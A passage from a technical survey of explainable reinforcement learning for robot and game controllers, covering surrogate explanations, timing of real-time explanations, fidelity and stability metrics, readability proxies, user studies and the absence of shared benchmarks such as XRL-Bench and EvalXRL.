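Because the network steers, the tree only has to explain states that the network reaches, which are the states the tree was trained on. This also avoids the growing errors that make distilled controllers fall. When the trees steered the vessel, they sometimes failed where the network succeeded. When they were used to explain the network, the best trees' outputs differed from the network's by an average of only 1% to 2% of each control's range.

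Large errors still occur, so the program should compare the two outputs at every step and hide the explanation when they disagree. This check would not catch a tree that gives the right action for the wrong reason, which can happen when inputs overlap, as they do on the A1. The formula also leaves out the threshold tests that led to the leaf, and a leaf that holds only a constant gives no explanation.

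Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and operators. A developer can study plots of every input, action and contribution without time pressure, but the researchers say nobody could use these plots in real time. The operator's display adds up each input's importance across the five thruster controls and combines the inputs under four labels: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The researchers had not yet tested either display with users.

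Four bars are much easier to read than dozens of numbers, but they can jump when the vessel crosses from one leaf to another. The display could show a change only after it has lasted half a second. That delay would suit a slow vessel, but on HalfCheetah it would be longer than a typical short cycle.

### Explaining fewer moments

Another approach is to explain only when someone asks or something unusual happens. The navigation robot in *Trust Through Transparency* had fewer long delays when a person triggered the explanations than when the program started one every 25 seconds. A likely reason is that a 50-second explanation was still running when the next one began.

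Automatic triggers can respond to a rare phase change, a high estimated risk or a disagreement between surrogate and expert. They need to be very reliable, because the controller takes so many steps. A trigger that fires wrongly on one step in 1,000 would produce a false alarm every 20 seconds at 50 Hz. If each explanation took 20 seconds to write, the system would spend all its time explaining false alarms. Requiring several suspicious steps in a row would reduce false alarms, but the trigger would then miss very brief events.

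The program must also keep the last few seconds of data in memory, because the cause of a stumble usually comes before the trigger. Otherwise it may explain the robot's attempt to recover but not why the robot stumbled.

A third option is to describe the task or the gait instead of single steps. For HalfCheetah, a display could report which cycle had been more common over the last five seconds. That covers 10 to 17 cycles, and a reader could easily follow an update every few seconds. But the display would be slow to show a sudden change, because most of its data would come from before the change.

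*RoboInter* (2026) presents robot models that can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which made them more robust but slower. In one version, a slow process handles the reasoning while a faster one produces the actions, and neither waits for the other. The written reasoning may then describe an outdated plan, so each explanation should show the time it refers to.

### Recording now and explaining later

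A recording removes both time limits. HalfCheetah's 17 inputs and six torques take up less than 7 megabytes an hour at four bytes per number. Even a robot with many more sensors could store its observations and actions in little space, unless they include camera images.

Computing time still matters if someone wants to explain the whole recording. An hour at 50 Hz contains 180,000 steps, which would take one computer about 21 days at 10 seconds per explanation, or nine minutes at 0.003 seconds. But the last five seconds before a fall contain only 250 steps, which would take about 42 minutes even with the slow method.

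Xiong and colleagues describe a slower investigation in a commercial fighting game. Engineers expected the computer-controlled fighters to follow a certain attack with a special move, but the fighters usually attacked twice first. The engineers replayed a recorded fight and used TabularSHAP to examine the second attack. They found that the fighter didn't use the special move mainly because an input marked it as unavailable. They traced this to a programming error that made the game treat a fighter as off the ground after an attack. After they fixed the error, the fighters learned the combination.

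Engineers can also design the situations they want to explain. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) examines a controller for industrial compressed air. The researchers varied pressure and demand in a planned sequence, calculated SHAP values at every step and plotted them against time. *ReShap* (2026) also uses collected runs to calculate SHAP values and fit surrogates. For a walking robot, an engineer could push the simulated body at different points in the stride and see which inputs became important.

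### Which uses need an immediate answer

Engineers rarely need real-time explanations to debug a controller. They can pause a simulator or replay a log, and a detailed explanation the next day is usually more useful than a vague one during the run.

Accident investigators need data recorded in real time, but they can work out the explanation later. They need the network's observations and weights and, if it has memory, either its memory values or a complete log since the last reset from which to recompute them. The log should also include the time of each command, because a late command can cause a fall even if the command itself was correct.

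A person who asks a robot why it did something will notice a delay of seconds, but not one of milliseconds. The system could show a prepared sentence based on the current node of a graph almost at once, and a language model could add detail later.

How long an operator has to intervene depends on the robot. The simulated vessel starts up to 400 metres from its berth. At an average of 1 metre per second, docking would take nearly seven minutes, so an operator would have time to look at four bars and decide whether to take over. An object dropped from 1 metre lands in 0.45 seconds. A tipping humanoid takes somewhat longer to fall, but not long enough for someone to read a sentence and press a stop button.

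On a fast robot, a program therefore has to intervene, as Shefin and colleagues' shield does when the estimated risk is too high. The program needs a reliable warning within a few control steps, but not a human-readable reason. The operator needs a simple signal that the robot has stopped or changed policy, and can read the explanation once it is safe.

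## How the quality of an explanation is measured

An operator can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it is true. Researchers judge explanations by comparing them with what the network computes, measuring how simple they are, or testing what people can do with them. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. It may be short and clear but false, or accurate but no help to the person who needs it.

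### Changing the inputs to test a ranking

Many methods explain an action by ranking the inputs behind it. A program can test the ranking by altering the inputs at the top, which should change the action a lot, and those at the bottom, which should hardly change it. Xiong and colleagues use four scores of this kind in XRL-Bench, their software for comparing explanation methods:

| Score | What the program alters | What it measures | Better when |
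|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Sets the K most important inputs to zero | Share of actions that stay the same | Low |
| AUM | Sets the K least important inputs to zero | Share of actions that stay the same | High |
| PGI | Adds slight noise to the K most important inputs | Average change in the output | High |
| PGU | Adds slight noise to the K least important inputs | Average change in the output | Low |

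AIM and AUM stand for "accuracy on important (or unimportant) features masked", where masking means replacing a value with zero. PGI and PGU stand for "prediction gap on important (or unimportant) feature perturbation". If masking the top input changes the action in 70 of 100 recorded observations, AIM is 0.3 for K = 1. The formula for PGI is

$$\text{PGI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

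Here $f$ is the network's output, $x$ is the observation, and $x'$ is the same observation with noise added to its top K inputs. For PGU, the noise is added to the bottom K inputs instead. The program repeats each calculation for every K and takes the area under the resulting curve, which avoids having to choose a single K.

Zero is a poor replacement for a sensor reading because the robot may be unable to produce it. If a knee bends only between −2.7 and −0.9 radians, setting its angle to zero describes a straight leg, which is beyond the joint's limit. Setting the torso height to zero puts the body at floor level while the leg angles still describe a standing robot, so its feet would be underground. Training never included such postures, so the network's output for them is close to arbitrary. The action may therefore change because the posture is impossible rather than because the knee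 mattered.

Masking can also make an important input look irrelevant. The body is nearly upright for most of a normal walk, so its tilt is already close to zero, and masking it with zero would leave most actions almost unchanged. A ranking that put tilt first would then get a bad AIM score, even if the policy relied on tilt to recover from a push.

Many training programs subtract the average from each input, so zero stands for the average reading. Each value masked to zero is then possible by itself, but an average knee angle may still contradict the actual height and foot contact. Replacing all of a leg's readings with those from another recorded moment would at least keep that leg's readings consistent with each other.

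Slight noise stays closer to real postures, but its size affects the result. For example, a controller might compute a torque as 2 × angle + 0.1 × speed. In the recordings, the angle varies by about 0.01 radians and the speed by about 10 radians per second, so the speed changes the torque by about 1 and the angle by only 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the torque by an average of 0.16 when added to the angle and by 0.008 when added to the speed. PGI would therefore favour a ranking that put the angle first. Scaling the noise to each input's normal variation would correct this.

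Xiong and colleagues themselves write that noise-based scores lack a solid theoretical basis, and that noise of different sizes and directions affects a complex network differently. They also suggest that the TabularLIME method did well on PGI and PGU because it perturbs the inputs with respect to the same target action as the scores do, in which case its good results may show only that the method and the test work alike.

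Some methods give negative contributions, so "most important" can mean either the largest values or the largest absolute values. Xiong and colleagues calculated every score both ways and reported the better result. This slightly favours methods that produce negative values, because the two scores are identical for methods that produce only positive ones.

AIM and AUM also count unchanged actions, so for continuous torques an engineer would have to choose a tolerance or measure the average change, as PGI does. All four scores cover only the next action, so they can't show whether an input keeps the robot upright over the next two seconds.

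### Stability under small changes

A ranking that changes completely when a sensor reading shifts by a thousandth is hard to trust. XRL-Bench measures this with relative input stability (RIS), a score that Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|,\ \varepsilon \right)}$$

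Here $e_x$ is the list of contributions for observation $x$, $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of $x$, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The program tests many copies and keeps the highest ratio. If one input changes by 1% and its contribution changes by 10%, the ratio is 10. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

An explanation should sometimes change between similar observations. When a foot touches the ground, a tiny difference in height can lead to a very different torque, for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare only observations for which the model predicts the same label. The formula in XRL-Bench omits this condition, so it can count the difference between a reason for pushing left and a reason for pushing right as instability. The condition doesn't apply directly to a walking robot, because its actions are torques rather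 than labels. A measure for walking robots would have to compare only observations with nearly equal torques.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose dividing by the change in the model's output or internal activations instead of its input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) includes both versions in its overview of stability measures. On a robot, dividing by the change in torque would allow the explanation to change quickly when the controller's behaviour does.

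Percentage changes can be misleading near zero. A contribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has doubled, though both values are negligible. A joint's speed passes through zero whenever the joint reverses direction, so this problem would often arise with a walking robot.

A method that gives the same contributions for every observation has a perfect relative input stability (RIS) of 0, so stability is useful only in an explanation that has already passed a fidelity test.

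### Agreement compared with chance

The simplest measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of steps at which it picks the same action as the expert. That share means little without a baseline. In a 2025 preprint, Oh distilled a network that plays CartPole into a linear student and reported a "student fidelity score" of 49.02%. CartPole has two actions, so if the score is the share of matching actions, choosing at random would score 50% on average. Oh does not make this comparison and concludes that partial transfer of the expert's behaviour is feasible.

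Oh also reports that the distillation loss, which measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the expert's, fell from about 0.32 to 0.28. These figures need a baseline too. A student that always gave each action a 50% chance would have a loss between 0 and 0.69, depending on how decisive the expert was.

Chance agreement can be much higher than 50%. In XRL-Bench's recordings of the game Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. A student that never flapped would match it at 91% of steps and lose the game. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

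$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side picks each action. For the student that never flaps, both are 0.91, so κ is 0. A perfect copy has a κ of 1.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reports both raw agreement and κ for a different task, in which two people sorted written comments into categories. They agreed on 78% of the comments, but κ was only 0.63, which implies that they would have agreed on about 41% by chance.

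R-squared is the usual score for continuous actions. It already includes a baseline, but that baseline can be too easy to beat when joint targets change slowly, as the A1's do.

### Measuring readability without people

A surrogate with perfect fidelity may still be too complicated to read. User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make instead. They start from two meanings of *simulatability*: how easily a person can work out one action, and how easily a person can read the whole policy. They use the time a computer takes to calculate an action as a proxy for the first, and the size of the policy in bytes as a proxy for the second.

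Different types of policy usually run on different software, which would make their times incomparable. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* each policy, rewriting it as plain Python code that spells out every multiplication, addition and comparison in sequence. Before unfolding, small and large policies of the same type had almost the same scores.

One of their unfolded policies drives the car in MountainCar. It has two inputs, the position $x$ and the velocity $v$, and calculates a score for each of its three actions:

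$$\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\
y_{\text{none}} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630 \\
y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the results are:

| Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | Push right |
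| −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | Push left |

A negative velocity means that the car is rolling left. Subtracting the formula for "right" from the one for "left" shows that pushing left beats pushing right whenever

$$v < 0.044x + 0.013$$

At position −0.5, the car switches from pushing left to pushing right at a velocity of about −0.009. Around there, it pushes in the direction it is already moving, unless it is rolling left very slowly, and so builds up enough speed to leave the valley. It uses the "no push" option only at high speed. At position 0.4, just short of the goal, it coasts if its velocity is above about 0.032.

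Calculating one action takes six multiplications, six additions and subtractions, and two comparisons, which a person can do by hand. But the useful explanation, that the car pushes in the direction it is rolling, came from rearranging the formulas, and neither running time nor size measures how easy that is.

Trees ran faster than neural networks because a tree uses only one path for each action. A large tree could still be bigger than a network with a similar number of parameters, because it contains many paths that are not used for any given action. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong.

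Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the two scores, running time and size, from the properties of each task. The number of inputs was the best predictor, with 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. The next best predictor of running time, the length of the expert's runs, had 11%. This is partly because more inputs require more calculations. A linear policy for HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, needs 17 multiplications for every torque, whatever the inputs mean. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who wants a readable policy should start by removing inputs the robot doesn't need.

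### Is fast code readable code?

Kohler and colleagues offer two checks on their measures, though they did not ask anyone to read the policies. Trees' advantage on running time agrees with earlier user studies of classifiers, and neural networks that scored as more readable took much less time to verify formally.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran a more direct test, though with classifiers instead of controllers. They asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's yes-or-no answer by hand, and then to say what the answer would be after a small change to the inputs. The models were trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums that give a yes or no) and neural networks with just three hidden units. Among the 930 people who passed the checks, the shares of correct answers were:

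| Model | Original inputs | Slightly changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the network's 54% was not distinguishable from that.

Slack and colleagues found that people took longer when a model needed more operations, but accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. Some spent more than half an hour on one small network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, although only the networks in their study were that large. An EBM for HalfCheetah needs 102 look-ups for one control step, so a person could probably work out one torque correctly but might well make mistakes when working out all six.

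A computer's running time also doesn't reflect how hard each operation is for a person. Multiplying 30.830 by −0.01 takes a processor about as long as comparing two numbers, but a person finds the comparison much easier. Size in bytes can penalize changes that make a program easier to read. Kohler and colleagues' MountainCar program refers to the velocity as `s[1]`. Renaming it `velocity` would help any reader but worsen the program's score by making it longer.

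Research on ordinary software is similarly mixed. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior engineers agree on how hard eight pieces of code were to understand. They then gave the code to 44 students and compared 14 common measures with the engineers' ranking. The best measure was how long the students took to answer questions about what the code does with given inputs. The students' own difficulty ratings were a weak measure, and questions about syntax, such as how many loops there are, were useless or misleading. The study supports timing people, but it isn't evidence for timing a processor. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports only small correlations between measurements of code and how well people understand it.

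Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, follow Kohler and colleagues but measure a tree's size by counting its leaves. Their program removes branches and reruns the policy to measure the lost reward. On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, it cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206. This makes the policy 32 times simpler by size, but only about twice as simple by running time if both trees are balanced, because the number of tests for one action falls from ten to five. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read if its tests make sense, and that user studies are still needed.

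Running time after unfolding is a fair estimate of how long someone needs to work out one action of a small policy. It is a weaker guide to whether they will get the action right, and it can't measure whether they understand the policy's goal.

### Testing what people can do

Most studies don't test explanations on people at all. According to a later paper by Towers and colleagues, only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study. Those that do often ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings record opinions, and that researchers should also measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Here are their main tasks, with possible versions for a walking robot:

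| Task | Main difficulty | Version for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Hard to set up for continuous actions | Say which foot will land next |
| Identify the overall goal | Requires several agents trained with different rewards | Say whether the robot is saving energy or keeping its body level |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Researchers disagree on what counts as a sub-goal | Say whether the robot is about to turn or stop |
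| Say what would change the action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation | Say how hard a push would make the robot step sideways |
| Work with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation | Carry a load together |

An explanation must not contain the answer to the question used to test it. If it states the next action, for example, asking people to predict that action tests only their reading comprehension. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording how long people take to answer, although this measure is noisy.

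Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people an image from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each image appeared with explanations of all four agents, so people could not identify the goal from the image alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

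Everyone saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each. They also rated their own understanding from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

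People felt that they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with the sentence were barely better than chance. They rated the reward chart lowest, though it had the second-highest accuracy. When people using the sentence were "very confident" in an answer, they were right only 21% of the time. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, except for five answers at the lowest confidence level. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with other tasks also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident.

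The reward chart's result came mostly from one goal. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and did so 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. The video was the only explanation that clearly beat chance for every goal.

The video may also have succeeded because people can often guess a goal by watching behaviour. That is useful, but it doesn't show that they learned anything about how the network decides. An explanation of a walking robot's controller has to help people more than watching the robot does. The study also lacked attention checks during the survey, some participants were confused, and the agents did not always play well.

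Narayan's study adds two useful measures of understanding, the size of each mistake and how much people remember later. After seeing examples, 39 people predicted the paths of simulated robots in small grid worlds. Narayan marked each path as right or wrong and also calculated its *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best path, so a prediction that is one square off counts as a smaller mistake than one that goes the opposite way. Thirty people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Asking people to explain their answers or to correct deliberate mistakes seemed to help them remember, but the differences were not statistically significant.

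### The few tests that involve robots

The closest test with a continuous controller appears in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023). The policy is a decision tree with a short linear formula in each leaf, trained to drive a simulated car on a motorway. In an online survey, 34 people worked out the acceleration and lane change the policy would command from a set of inputs, using a drawing of the tree, the same rules as text, and a neural network.

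People were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with both the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret. The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Neither a picture of the traffic nor practice helped. The survey tested whether people could follow the calculation, not whether they could predict where the car would go. In a separate demonstration, a policy of this type ran on 14 small physical robots while a display lit up the active branches of the tree.

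*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) measured preference by asking 33 people to rate how useful six explanations were after they looked at a still image of a kitchen robot and read about its behaviour. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants considered the more practical question of whether they would want a robot arm to do a job in their home, given its estimated chance of success and its record on similar tasks. This information describes how well the robot performs, not why its controller chooses an action.

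No one seems to have published a test like the Ms. Pacman study for a legged robot's learned controller. One could train several A1 policies, each rewarded for something different, such as saving energy, keeping the body level or sparing a weak leg. Participants would watch a short clip, with or without an explanation, and say which policy was in control. They could then predict whether the robot would stay upright after a push. The group that saw only the clip would be the baseline, because people can beat chance too easily just by watching the robot move.

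## Why no standard benchmark exists and what that costs

A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare methods directly. For explanations of robot controllers, it would have to fix the tasks, the trained policies, the information each method may use, and the scoring rules. Researchers need to share the policies as well as the tasks because two networks trained on HalfCheetah can learn different gaits and need different explanations. They also need to agree on what information is allowed, because a method that can read the weights or restart the simulator has an advantage over one that uses only recordings.

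No published benchmark seems to fix all four for a robot's learned controller. Of the 238 works that Saulières counted as squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their explanations with another method's.

### XRL-Bench and its changing winners

Xiong and colleagues supplied trained networks and recordings for six games so that researchers could use the same tasks and policies. The games are Lunar Lander, CartPole, Flappy Bird, Breakout, Pong and a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs and 52 possible actions. The recordings range from 3,776 steps for Breakout to 219,392 for Lunar Lander. A researcher needs only a few lines of code to load a policy, run an explanation method and calculate its scores.

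In all six XRL-Bench games, the policy picks from a fixed list of actions, and no game involves a walking robot or a robot arm. All seven explanation methods in the benchmark rank the inputs behind a single action. Scoring requires such a ranking, so XRL-Bench can't score a phase map or a policy graph.

Even among these seven similar methods, the winner depends on the score. Here are their ranks on Lunar Lander, worked out from the published scores. AIM and AUM replace inputs with zero, PGI and PGU add noise to them, and RIS measures stability:

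| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3= | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 3= | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| TabularLIME | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SARFA | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, ranks first when the test masks inputs and fifth when it adds noise. Across the four games with numerical inputs, it won seven of eight masking comparisons but only one of eight noise comparisons. TabularLIME ranks fifth with masking and first with noise. DeepSHAP has the best average rank but does not rank first on any of the four fidelity scores. Xiong and colleagues devised the two masking scores and took the noise scores from earlier work.

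XRL-Bench also lacks a random ranking as a baseline, which would have shown that six of the seven methods did worse than chance on Flappy Bird by this comparison. A random ranking would have a roughly equal AIM and AUM, because masking its "important" inputs would change about as many actions as masking its "unimportant" ones. A useful ranking should have a much lower AIM than AUM, but the six methods had a *higher* AIM. DeepSHAP, for example, had an AIM of 0.542 and an AUM of 0.472.

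Xiong and colleagues conclude that those six methods failed to find the important inputs. The test could also be flawed, since zero can be an unrealistic value for an input. To find out which, researchers would need a policy whose important inputs they already knew.

### A collection of simulated robots

The policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled are closer to a robot benchmark. The experts they distilled from are public networks, including controllers for four MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Hopper and Swimmer). Each distillation used either 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps, so no distilled policy had more data than the others in its group. The scores are reward, running time and size. They released some of the distilled policies as baselines, along with measurements of all of them, so someone with a new kind of tree could compare it with thousands of existing policies.

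To enter, though, an explanation has to be a program that outputs an action. An EBM or a formula qualifies, but a phase map, a ranking of inputs or a set of named neurons does not. The scores also leave out fidelity, so a student that performs well by acting differently from the expert can beat one that copies the expert closely, which is the wrong result for someone who wants to understand the expert.

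The thresholds for "solving" a task are also low enough that a readable policy can pass them without coming near the best known gait. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, less than a third of the 9,668 that Yasui and colleagues' policy earned. Raffin and colleagues' wave controller, which has no neural network and receives no observations, reached 2,532. For Hopper, Kohler and colleagues lowered the usual threshold from 3,800 to 2,000, noting that one of the public experts earned only 2,200.

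### Scoring an explanation by the repair it leads to

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test that accepts explanations of any form. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a broken policy and an explanation method to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The agent could use the method as often as its budget allowed, change the code, retrain the policy and submit a repair. The score is

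$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance of the broken policy, $P_{\text{post}}$ is its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of a policy that never had the fault. Suppose a healthy runner earns 9,000 and a broken one 2,000. A repair that brings the return to 5,500 scores 0.5.

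A good coding agent might have fixed much of the fault without help, so EvalXRL includes a control with no explanation method. If the agent reaches 0.3 in that case, the method contributed 0.2. In another control, the agent gets a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty remains once the cause is known.

The candidate tasks are navigating a small grid with treasures and pits, cooling a data centre, and controlling traffic lights at several junctions. The cooling task has continuous actions, but none of the tasks involves a robot. The nine candidate faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, a cooling policy trained on summer weather and used in winter, and a policy that gives too little weight to future rewards.

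In the last of these, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away counts for only $10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$, while a treasure worth 1 that is two steps away counts for 0.09, so the agent goes for the small treasure. With the correct factor, the values are about 9.5 and 0.98. An explanation that showed how little the agent values distant rewards should lead a developer to the fault.

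Rachum and colleagues had not run a pilot when they published this design in August 2026. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They cite a 2023 study by Mills and colleagues in which no method for explaining language models did better than giving no explanation.

They plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault, with the final number depending on the pilot. Six may be too few to show that a method does harm on one particular fault. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 0.3 for a single fault. Averaging over nine faults would reduce it to about 0.1, which is enough to compare methods overall.

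The design has other weaknesses, most of which Rachum and colleagues discuss. The agent receives each method as a package of papers, code and examples, so a better manual could raise the score without any change to the method. The language model may have learned typical bugs from its training data. It also processes text and numbers differently from the way a person views a picture, which could put phase maps at a disadvantage. The researchers suggest interviewing about 12 engineers to see whether human readers agree with the results.

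Some evidence suggests that explanations help people in tests like this. In a 2021 study described by Rachum and colleagues, Olson and colleagues hid the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they were given explanations showing how a changed image would have changed the agent's action.

### Eleven studies and almost no comparisons

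The cost of having no benchmark is easiest to see by putting studies of walking and running robots side by side:

| Study | Robot | Policy studied | Main scores | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, 2018 | HalfCheetah | Network with a return of 4,189 | Return | The network |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2020 | HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2D | Readable policies trained directly | Return | Two standard training algorithms |
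| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | HalfCheetah | Six kinds of small network | Match between neurons and conditions | Each other |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | A1, ANYmal, Cassie | Networks trained for the study | Distance covered, steering precision | The unaided policy, a policy with vision |
| Castillo and colleagues, 2023 | Digit | Policy with a compact code | Range of speeds followed | A conventional planner |
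| Rush and colleagues, 2023 | ANYmal | Network with memory | Tangling | The network's own outputs |
| Acero and Li, 2024 | A1 | PPO networks for four gaits | R-squared, reward | The networks, other surrogates |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2025 | HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Hopper, Swimmer | Public networks | Return, running time, size | Other kinds of student |
| Yasui and colleagues, March 2026 | HalfCheetah | Network with a return of 9,668 | Transition entropy, R-squared | Nothing |
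| Yasui and colleagues, May 2026 | Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D | One network per robot | External concentration, direction of rotation | Their earlier method |
| Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026 | Spot | Two kinds of network | Effective rank | Each other |

Eleven studies make 55 pairs, of which 17 have a robot in common. Only three of those pairs also share a main score, and they all come from the studies by Bastani, Akrour and Kohler and their colleagues, which report returns on HalfCheetah. But these studies did not start from the same network, and Akrour and colleagues did not copy a network at all, so a higher return could come from a better expert instead of a better method. Yasui and colleagues made the only like-for-like comparison between two studies, by rerunning their own earlier method.

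Even studies that use the same model and the same score can be impossible to compare. Acero and Li report R-squared values of 0.96 to 0.99 for their EBMs, and Yasui and colleagues report 0.61 to 0.90 for theirs. The higher values don't show that Acero and Li's explanations are better, because the two experiments were set up differently. The A1's input includes its previous action, which makes the next one easier to predict, and HalfCheetah's does not. Acero and Li had 30,000 steps per gait, while Yasui and colleagues split 5,000 steps among ten phases, the smallest of which had 251. Acero and Li's EBMs could also use pairs of inputs.

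Splitting the data by phase lowers R-squared even if the errors stay the same size. Suppose a torque has a total variance of 1, with 0.6 from differences between phases and 0.4 from variation within them. If the model's errors have a variance of 0.1, R-squared is $1 - 0.1/1 = 0.90$ over the whole run but only $1 - 0.1/0.4 = 0.75$ within a phase.

Without agreed scores, researchers also tend to test a method on the quality they designed it to improve. In their follow-up, Yasui and colleagues introduced two new scores, and their new method beat the old one on both for all three robots. They also calculated the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, with 1 as the best value. The old method scored higher on Ant (0.474 against 0.422) and Walker2D (0.543 against 0.493), and the new one only on HalfCheetah (0.693 against 0.665). They argue that the silhouette score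 favours a small number of clusters and ignores the order of the phases. That objection is fair, but readers who want to know which map is better can rely only on the new method's designers.

Disagreements between studies are easier to explain when the studies use the same policies, as research on robot arms shows. Ahmed and colleagues and Swann and colleagues both looked for meaningful features in OpenVLA and π0.5, but disagreed about how many features are general. Because both groups studied the same models, Ahmed and colleagues could point to two differences in procedure. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations before fitting and had a person name each feature. Ahmed and colleagues did not average them and chose names by a fixed rule that they checked on new recordings. If each group had trained its own model, the disagreement could just as well have come from the models.

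### Why the field has no common test

The most basic obstacle to a standard benchmark is that explanations take different forms. A phase map shows that HalfCheetah's phase 5 leads to phase 0 or phase 6, a ranking orders 17 inputs, and a tree calculates a torque. R-squared applies only to the tree, and transition entropy only to the map.

Users of explanations also want different things, so a summary that is ideal for a bystander may be useless to a developer. Even if researchers agreed on a common form of explanation, they would still need to decide which users' needs a benchmark should test.

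The correct explanation is also rarely known. Researchers can test an image classifier on labelled photographs, but nobody can label the true reason a controller outputs a particular knee torque. When several inputs carry the same information, as they do on the A1, surrogates that attribute the torque to different inputs can fit the recordings equally well.

Testing explanations on people would avoid some of these problems, but it is expensive. Saulières found user studies in only 55 of the 238 works. EvalXRL tests four methods and two controls on nine faults with six runs each, which makes 324 repairs. If each repair took an engineer one day, the comparison would need 324 working days, and it would have to start again whenever someone proposed a new method. Rachum and colleagues chose a language model largely for this reason.

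Differences in robot hardware also make a standard benchmark difficult. The A1, Digit and Spot have different joints and sensors, and a laboratory that owns one usually cannot repeat an experiment done on another. Even in simulation, HalfCheetah's policy outputs torques 20 times a second while the A1's outputs joint targets 50 times a second, so an error of 0.1 on one is not comparable to an error of 0.1 on the other.

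### One form, one purpose or one score

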